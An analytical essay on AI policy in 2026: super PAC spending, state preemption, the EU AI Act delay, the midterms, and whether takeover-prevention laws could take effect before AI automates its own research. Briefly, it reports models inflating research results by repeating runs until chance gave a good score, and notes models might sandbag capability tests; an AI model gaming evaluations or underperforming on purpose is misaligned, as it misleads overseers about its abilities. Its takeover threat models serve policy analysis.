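Much of the AI money in the 2026 US elections went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress.

They belong mainly to two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First, which Carson leads, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic donated to a non-profit associated with Public First on the condition that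 the money not be used on elections, but that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million.

The largest fight was over a Democratic congressional primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so even if the industry's money helped defeat Bores, it may not have gained the industry an ally. Sledge counts $21.3 million in spending by the networks on that race, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries.

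Afterwards the networks became much more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The main exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*), and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. But the election results are weak evidence that the money failed. Democrats did so well in November that most Republicans backed by either network lost, whatever their views on AI. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats, where a donor can't change the result but can earn a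 future legislator's gratitude.

The prospect of future spending may also change how legislators behave. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent to defeat Bores might hesitate to sponsor the next RAISE Act. The industry could easily spend more. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day, and one day of that is more than both networks together spent on those 68 seats.

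Ads from these groups can make it hard for voters to see what the donors want. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". A candidate who wins on either message has no mandate from voters on AI.

### The White House and the race with China

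The Trump administration called its 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*. When the heads of the leading companies asked for a slowdown in September 2026, the president wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. He added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, but this does him little political harm while so few people base their vote on AI.

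The AI race is an argument against rules that would slow American developers, but a weak one against rules that wouldn't, such as a duty to report escaped agents. The administration hasn't treated the race as a reason to reject such rules. It demanded incident reports itself in October, and in June it gave Anthropic an order that led the company to withdraw its two newest models. Evidently, the White House will restrain AI companies when it chooses. Accepting a statute would be a larger concession, because the law would also bind the president and would stay in force after he leaves office.

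The companies have also tried to stay on good terms with the government. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale tells business clients that it expects the new Congress to examine AI companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom project.

### Europe's postponement

The European Union had already passed its law, the AI Act, but faced pressure to delay it. The Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In 2025, dozens of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were running late, and European leaders worried about falling further behind the United States and China.

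The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to the National Law Review. It delayed the duties until 2 December 2027 for most of these systems, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The delay leaves in place the separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, so it has little bearing on a sudden takeover, but it matters more for a gradual one. One postponed duty requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems and override their decisions, and companies will now have 16 more months to build their work around systems without such oversight. The episode also shows that passing a law doesn't end the lobbying, and that a distant starting date gives opponents time to get it moved.

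### The case for a light touch

Many opponents of strict AI laws object on principle and have no financial interest. In his book *Permissionless Innovation*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that governments should deal with problems as they appear, unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. On this view, officials can't predict which uses will prove valuable, rules written early tend to protect existing companies, and nobody notices the products that a rule prevented. Supporters point to the internet, which the US government chose to regulate lightly in the 1990s and which American companies came to dominate.

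Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) warns in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* of an appetite for "heavy-handed AI regulation". He notes that any bill has to get past a president who prefers light regulation, and sees this as an opportunity for a compromise that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

The argument is strong for most uses of AI. If a tutoring program gives bad lessons, schools can stop using it, whereas banning it in advance would have denied it to every pupil it might have helped. But the argument depends on being able to correct mistakes afterwards, and nobody could correct a takeover. Thierer's own exception for serious harm would allow rules to prevent one. The disagreement is then over whether the case for the danger is compelling yet, and people who put the risk near zero can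 consistently say it isn't.

Supporters of light regulation often prefer relying on lawsuits to requiring licences. But Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said that existing liability law could address some specific harms but would be inadequate for an existential risk.

### The fight over state rules

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It has become the central dispute in American AI policy because states have passed rules for frontier models and Congress hasn't.

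Companies reasonably complain that a developer may have to satisfy fifty legislatures, because a model released in one state is available in all of them. The strictest large state can then end up setting policy for the country. Defenders of state laws reply that overriding them before Congress has written a replacement would leave no rules at all.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it from a budget bill.

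In December 2025 President Trump tried to curb state AI laws by executive order instead. The order created a group of government lawyers to challenge these laws in court, asked the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome, and threatened some states' broadband funding. It could not itself repeal any state law, because a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to override one. The office of Representative Ted Lieu made this point the next day, saying that "only Congress can establish" a national framework that overrides state laws, as Broadband Breakfast reports. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois passed its own law the following summer.

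In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state rules for three years. A time limit lets Congress see how a federal system works before deciding whether to keep states out permanently, but three years is a long time given how fast AI is developing.

**The FRONTIER Act**, which the two introduced in July, has a narrower clause. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state could not require tougher audits than the federal ones. A state limit on computing power, such as the one in California's SB 27, might fall outside the three areas, but the courts would probably have to decide.

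On 19 November Trahan published a new summary that reverses the earlier approach. The federal law would override only weaker state laws and leave in place those that protect people more, "to create a federal floor". She had not published the text of a revised bill by the end of the month.

Suppose that federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident. Whether that deadline was a floor or a ceiling, it would replace California's 15-day limit. If another state required a report within 24 hours, a federal floor would leave that deadline in place, while a ceiling would replace it with the 72-hour one.

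For preventing a takeover, a federal floor is better than a ceiling set at the same level, because states can add to a floor if Congress has missed something. California's rules matter especially, since several of the leading developers have their headquarters there. But a floor may be harder to pass. The industry wants a single national standard more than anything else from Congress, and companies have much less reason to support a bill that leaves states free to go further. A strong ceiling could therefore be better than a weak floor, or a good floor that never becomes law.

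Lieu has said he would accept federal rules that displace state ones if they set a reasonable standard, but would reject a bill that treated the federal rules as a ceiling. According to Broadband Breakfast, he asks companies whether they would rather have rules from Washington or from fifty state governments.

### What lawmakers themselves think

The 99 to 1 vote shows that hardly any senators wanted to block state AI laws without replacing them. It is much weaker evidence about whether they fear a takeover, because many were defending laws on child safety or their own states' powers. Bills on AI control have sponsors from both parties, and the subject doesn't yet divide Congress along party lines as clearly as taxes or immigration do.

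Democrats are the more divided party on what to do. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes progressives who want moratoriums and protection for workers, and business-friendly members who prefer to pace AI development and bargain with data centre builders over local benefits. Others would start with states' existing disclosure rules, or with audits and limits on chip exports. Many new members have no settled position, and one party insider said "there is no plan."

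By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians, roughly 7% of the Commons and Lords combined, had backed a call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The campaign group ControlAI organised the call, and those who backed it included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. The signatures do not show what the other 93% think.

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass what it wants, so ministers' views matter more than those of individual MPs. Before winning the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models. By the end of 2025, the government still had not published a bill to introduce them.

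### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Franzen (2026) explains in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that they will be able to investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block the president's nominees. None of this needs his signature. Representative Greg Casar promised before the election that Democrats would call the heads of AI companies before Congress, and WilmerHale expects questions about how the companies test models and monitor them after release. Under oath, executives may have to disclose things that no current law requires them to report.

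The result also probably ends any chance of overriding state laws without a serious federal replacement. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, writes that it upended Republican plans for preemption.

Passing a law is harder. WilmerHale counted 256 Democrats in the House and 55 in the Senate, with a few seats still undecided. The table is based on the assumption that every member votes and every Democrat votes in favour.

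| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 256 | None |
| End a filibuster (unlimited debate) in the Senate | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 256 | 34 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 55 | 12 |

A moderate bill could win five Republican senators, given how many Republicans have sponsored one. Winning the twelve needed to override a veto would be harder, so the president's veto still matters. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, makes the same point about any federal AI legislation. A veto can shape a bill even if the president never uses it, because sponsors remove whatever they think he would reject.

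Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, is more hopeful. He expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He reasons that Republicans will feel freer to defy Trump after such a defeat, that companies will soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president, and that Trump may decide his advisers misled him. Each of these is plausible, but the forecast also depends on all the Democratic factions agreeing quickly on one bill, and Hashim concedes that with Trump "nothing is certain".

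Democrats could also put AI rules into a bill the president would struggle to block, such as the annual defence act. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal a law protecting internet companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode him within days, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Members of both parties wanted the rest of the act, whereas a standalone AI bill would have no other provisions to attract votes for an override.

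By early December, none of the main bills had passed. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee, the FRONTIER Act had a new outline but no new text, and the Sanders-Casar ban was unlikely to pass in the outgoing Congress. All three will lapse in January unless they pass first. Lieu wants his shutdown bill passed before then. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, which makes him their fourth-ranking member and improves the bill's chances next year if it fails now.

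### Global law and ordinary politics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and one of the first people to write about AI takeover, thinks national laws of this kind are far too weak. In an essay for *Time* in March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Countries would track advanced chips and be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the ban, even in a country that hadn't signed the agreement. MIRI's later draft treaty has similar terms. He believes a single superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone, so if only one company or country held back, that would only change who builds it.

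*Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, an April 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, shifts the emphasis to politics, which is useful whatever one thinks of Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger. A global ban would have to begin with national governments, which answer to voters, donors and rivals who mostly care about other things. In the United States, a formal treaty needs approval from two thirds of the senators who vote. If all 100 voted, it would need 12 Republicans, the same number as a veto override. It would also need a president willing to negotiate it.

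Yudkowsky's reasoning does show a weakness in incremental politics. A compromise that wins five Republican senators might still permit the system he fears, and the legislators who passed it might feel they had dealt with the problem. But people who hold out for a worldwide ban could end up with nothing. The nuclear test ban came years before any limit on missiles, which is some evidence for starting small. Advocates of a ban can support reporting rules and audits now and keep working toward it, as long as the bill doesn't prevent states or a later Congress from going further.

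## Judging whether a law would arrive in time

Even a well-designed law that passes could take effect too late to prevent a takeover. A law is too late if it takes effect after the last date on which anyone could enforce it, which comes before the takeover itself. Rules on training have to apply before the dangerous training run begins, and a legal power to shut a system down has to exist while the developer can still switch it off.

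In a sudden takeover, there is a definite date after which a law can no longer help. A company could obey a judge's order to stop a model if it came on Monday, but by Friday this might be impossible because the model might be running on computers that nobody could find. People might recognise the date only after it had passed.

A gradual takeover has no clear deadline for passing a law, because people lose the power to reverse decisions bit by bit. Suppose a legislature has a 90% chance of being able to take some function back from AI today, and that this chance falls by a tenth of its value each year. It would be about 48% after six years and 31% after ten. A late law is therefore still worth passing, though it will probably achieve less.

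A law arrives in time if

time to recognise the problem + time to enact + time to put into effect ≤ time left.

A government that needs six months to recognise a problem, 20 to pass a law and three to bring it into force needs 29 months. If it has only 24, the law will arrive five months late. Legislators can shorten all three stages. Developers largely determine how much time the government has, and an agreement to slow down would give it more.

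### How long AI laws have taken

| Law | Bill introduced | Signed | Duties begin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, then SB 53 | February 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 23 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 52 months |

California's count starts with the earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, since SB 53 took up the same subject. SB 53 alone took about a year. The EU's total would be 64 months if it ran to August 2026, when the European Commission could first fine developers of general-purpose models. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for these models, but legislators added them during the negotiations. Legislators can therefore update a slow bill to cover new developments before it passes.

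Lawmakers choose much of the delay before a law takes effect. California's law took effect three months after the governor signed it, while New York's will have taken a year. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, doesn't require audits until January 2028, about 18 months later.

The table also leaves out the time it took to recognise the problem. Nine months passed between the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023 and the introduction of SB 1047. Including those months, California took about 32 months to go from that warning to a binding rule, which mostly requires disclosure.

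While California was making its law, the tasks that leading AI models could handle became roughly 90 times as long. METR measures the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model can complete in about half of its attempts. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives this figure as about four minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and about six hours for GPT-5.2, from late 2025. By May 2026 the figure had doubled to about 12 hours.

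### How close AI is to doing AI research

Nobody can measure the time left before an AI takeover. The closest measurable indicator is how much AI research AI systems can do, because the argument for a sudden takeover starts with AI automating that research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) repeats the company's target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. The company said in September that it had built a "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents did 3.1 working days of effort for every day its human researchers worked. But people still set priorities, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

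The agents have since improved. In October they completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks, up from 13%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users. OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

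A rough projection shows what these figures could mean for the target. On the shorter tasks, agents went from 0.30 successes per failure in March to 0.85 in October, a 2.85-fold rise in seven months. If the ratio kept rising at that rate until March 2028, agents would succeed about 92% of the time. A project that needed 20 such tasks in a row would then succeed without any correction only 19% of the time (0.92²⁰), so the outcome would depend heavily on whether agents could catch their own mistakes. The trend is weak evidence because it rests on two data points and researchers choose which tasks to hand over.

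The best outside evidence that AI R&D is speeding up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. It also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

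This estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the central estimate is right, then while a law that takes 23 months is being made, AI would progress as much as it would have in 46 months at the earlier pace. At 1.4 times, the figure is about 32 months.

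Epoch AI, a research group, found much less to worry about when it tested whether models could invent a new training technique. It gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Sol's method slowed training, and after allowing for that, it achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable's method achieved no improvement.

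Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical runs until chance produced a good score. Two newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still couldn't fully match it. The test covered one invention, and Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast. But a company that had to check every result this carefully would save much less time by automating its research.

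*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of research ability use narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check. It is harder to test whether an agent can choose a worthwhile question or recognize a wrong result. If those abilities improve slowly, OpenAI's success rates could keep rising for years while AI remains unable to do research independently.

### What forecasters expect

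The AI Futures Project interprets the same evidence very differently. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

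Their forecast moved quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that the group's expectations had hardly changed. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave a superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change, so the new forecast isn't independent of METR's estimate and shares its uncertainty. The group also wants a pause, though it published its methods so that others could check them.

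Google DeepMind has set thresholds for models that automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and Gemini 4 Argon had not reached them. In October 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch gave about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one before the end of 2027. Earlier forecasters expected much slower progress. In a 2023 survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers, described in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of doing every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047.

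| Source | Event | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, without a slowdown | Likely in 2027; their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | Target of March 2028 |
| FutureSearch, October 2026 | Google DeepMind reports crossing its AI research threshold | About 31% before the end of 2027 |
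| Survey in Transformer, 2023 | AI does every job better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |

Faster forecasts of AI progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. In December 2024, for example, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems in September 2026. Todd had also underestimated progress, giving such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

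The heads of AI companies expected progress slightly too early. Todd suggests that things they expected in six months typically took six to 18. In September 2026, OpenAI restated its target of building an automated researcher by March 2028, which was 18 months away. Multiplying those 18 months by one to three gives a range from March 2028 to March 2031. This range is only a rough guide, because Todd mostly scored predictions about test results and revenue, and an automated researcher is harder to define than either.

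### A law begun today

The next table takes a law that legislators begin in December 2026 and compares it with both ends of that range.

| Pace | Duties begin | Against March 2028 | Against March 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 alone (12 months) | December 2027 | 3 months early | 39 months early |
| New York (22 months) | October 2028 | 7 months late | 29 months early |
| California, with the veto (23 months) | November 2028 | 8 months late | 28 months early |
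| EU (52 months) | April 2031 | 37 months late | 1 month late |

At California's full pace, legislators would have had to start work on the law by April 2026 to meet OpenAI's date. An American legislature can still meet that date if it passes the law on its first attempt, but probably not if it needs a second. Under the AI Futures Project's forecast, even a law passed on the first attempt might come too late.

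OpenAI could miss its March 2028 target for an automated researcher or reach it early, and it intends the system to work under supervision. Even if it succeeds, a sudden takeover would require somebody to build a far more capable successor and lose control of it, which might take years or never happen. But a rule on how companies use automated researchers has to take effect before they use them, so March 2028 is a reasonable deadline for that rule.

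Legislators also already have bills to work from. California introduced SB 27 this month. Most of the state's laws take effect the January after they pass, so if the legislature passes the bill and the governor signs it in 2027, it could take effect in January 2028, two months before OpenAI's target. In Congress, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act have already done most of the drafting.

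### The cost of acting too early

Legislating sooner also carries risks. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, the law professor Skladany warns that legislators who act too early may discourage discovery, while those who wait may find the technology already doing harm and its new billionaires ready to capture the regulators. An early law can also target the wrong danger. Rules written in 2022 to stop chatbots from giving offensive answers would not have covered agents that break into another company's servers.

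Forecasts are a poor basis for fixing dates years ahead. If Congress had timed a pause using the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast, by November it would have wanted to change the date. The next revision could just as easily move the forecast in the opposite direction. Legislators who had warned of an imminent danger that didn't appear might struggle to win support for later rules.

How early to act therefore depends on what a rule costs. Waiting a year saves that year's cost, but the law fails if the last useful date falls within the year. Starting now is better if

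chance that the date falls within the year × harm the rule can be expected to prevent > cost of the rule for a year.

Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. A reporting rule that costs $100 million a year and has a 1% chance of preventing the catastrophe would prevent $100 billion of damage on average. It is worth starting now if the chance that the date falls within the year is above 0.1%. A pause that costs $1 trillion a year and has a 50% chance of preventing the catastrophe is worth starting now only if the chance that the date falls within the year is above 20%.

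Most people would consider a permanent loss of human control far worse than $10 trillion of damage, which lowers both figures but leaves a gap between them. Reporting rules make sense even for someone who finds the fastest forecasts unlikely, while justifying a pause takes much stronger evidence or a much greater fear of being wrong.

### Laws that tighten automatically

Legislators can also pass an expensive rule now that takes effect only when the evidence arrives. Skladany proposes adaptive laws that work this way. A trigger would switch on a rule when AI reached a set level, and a sliding scale would tighten a rule as AI improved. Legislators could also write a decision tree, with different rules for, say, rising and falling unemployment. Few of the rules would apply at first, and companies would know the later ones in advance.

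Some laws already work like this. In the United States, when unemployment in a state passes certain levels, people who have used up their ordinary benefits automatically become eligible for more weeks.

An AI law could require approval for using agents in AI research once they complete 80% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. If Congress passed the law and trained inspectors while the figure was still 35%, the rule could take effect 30 days after a company's agents reached 80%, instead of 23 months after. If the trend from March to October 2026 continued, OpenAI's agents would reach 80% around September 2027, so Congress would have to pass the law by summer 2027.

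OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made similar voluntary promises to match each dangerous ability with a safeguard. Skladany considers these promises inadequate because they don't bind every laboratory, carry no penalties and leave each company to decide what is sufficient.

OpenAI's experience shows that a trigger can work quickly and still do little to reduce total computing use. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted GPT-6 Astra to more secure research systems because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the reduction. A legal trigger that restricted only the model involved would probably have the same result, so a law meant to slow AI research would have to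 limit a company's total computing power.

Measurement is the weakest part of the idea. Government statisticians count the unemployed, but AI companies hold most of the data on automated research. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a staff survey with too small a sample and questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk.

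Even honest experts could disagree about whether a law's trigger had been met. A trigger set at twice the earlier pace of progress would have been met at Anthropic under some of METR's analyses but not others, and a company could spend months in court arguing over which analysis to use. Models might also underperform on purpose.

Legislators could reduce these problems by giving independent testers a right to the companies' data and by using several measurements, any one of which would be enough to trigger the law. Withholding data could also trigger it. A false alarm would do less damage if the first consequence were closer inspection rather than a ban.

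Some companies might accept part of this. OpenAI wants the law to make all leading developers publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for compulsory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown.

### Other ways to save time

Emergency powers nearly eliminate the time needed to enact a law, because officials use one that already exists. Anthropic disabled two models less than seven hours after receiving the government's order in June 2026. But these powers help only after someone has recognised the problem.

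Trained staff help officials recognise a problem sooner and put a new law into effect faster. METR's assessment took 11 weeks even with experienced people and a cooperative company. An agency that began hiring only after a law passed could spend its first year recruiting. Congress could fund evaluators now and have them follow a standard list of tasks. Epoch AI, for example, rates more than 60 AI research tasks from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates them. If the ratings for choosing research questions began to rise as quickly as those for writing code, officials would have a warning that didn't depend on any company's forecast.

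Expiry dates make it less risky to act early, because a mistaken rule ends unless legislators renew it. They suit a pause, because an unjustified pause does more harm the longer it lasts. They are riskier for a rule that needs to stay in force. The US ban on many semi-automatic rifles, for example, ended in 2004 because Congress had given it a ten-year limit and didn't renew it. A reporting rule can be permanent because it imposes little burden.

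Shortening the wait before a passed law takes effect is simpler still. Companies that already publish safety frameworks don't need a year to prepare for a law that requires them to. Audit requirements can reasonably take effect later, since few people are qualified to do audits yet, but a legislature could apply them to the largest developers first.

### Signs that action is on time or late

| What to watch | On time | Late |
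|---|---|---|
| Federal rules | Congress passes a law in 2027 that takes effect within months | The bills lapse again, or the duties start after March 2028 |
| California's SB 27 | In force by January 2028 | Vetoed, or postponed after pressure from companies |
| Measuring automated research | Government evaluators see companies' raw data | Companies publish what they choose and redact the rest |
| Unaided success on tasks of four to eight hours | An approval rule is ready before agents reach 80% | Agents pass 80% while Congress is still debating |
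| A company reports that AI is automating its research | The report sets off an inspection or a limit | No law requires anyone to respond |
| Dependence on AI in hospitals, banks and government | Staff regularly practise working without it | Nobody remembers how |

The last row matters most for a gradual takeover, because laboratory test results would not show how much control people had given up. An organisation that can still do its work without AI for a week can still refuse to hand over more control. Legislators could require essential services to practise working without AI for that long, without settling any argument about superintelligence.

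The measurement row is already worrying for a sudden takeover, because Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence in November. The easiest sign to check is the date a bill would take effect. That date is public long before the vote, and a single amendment can make it earlier.
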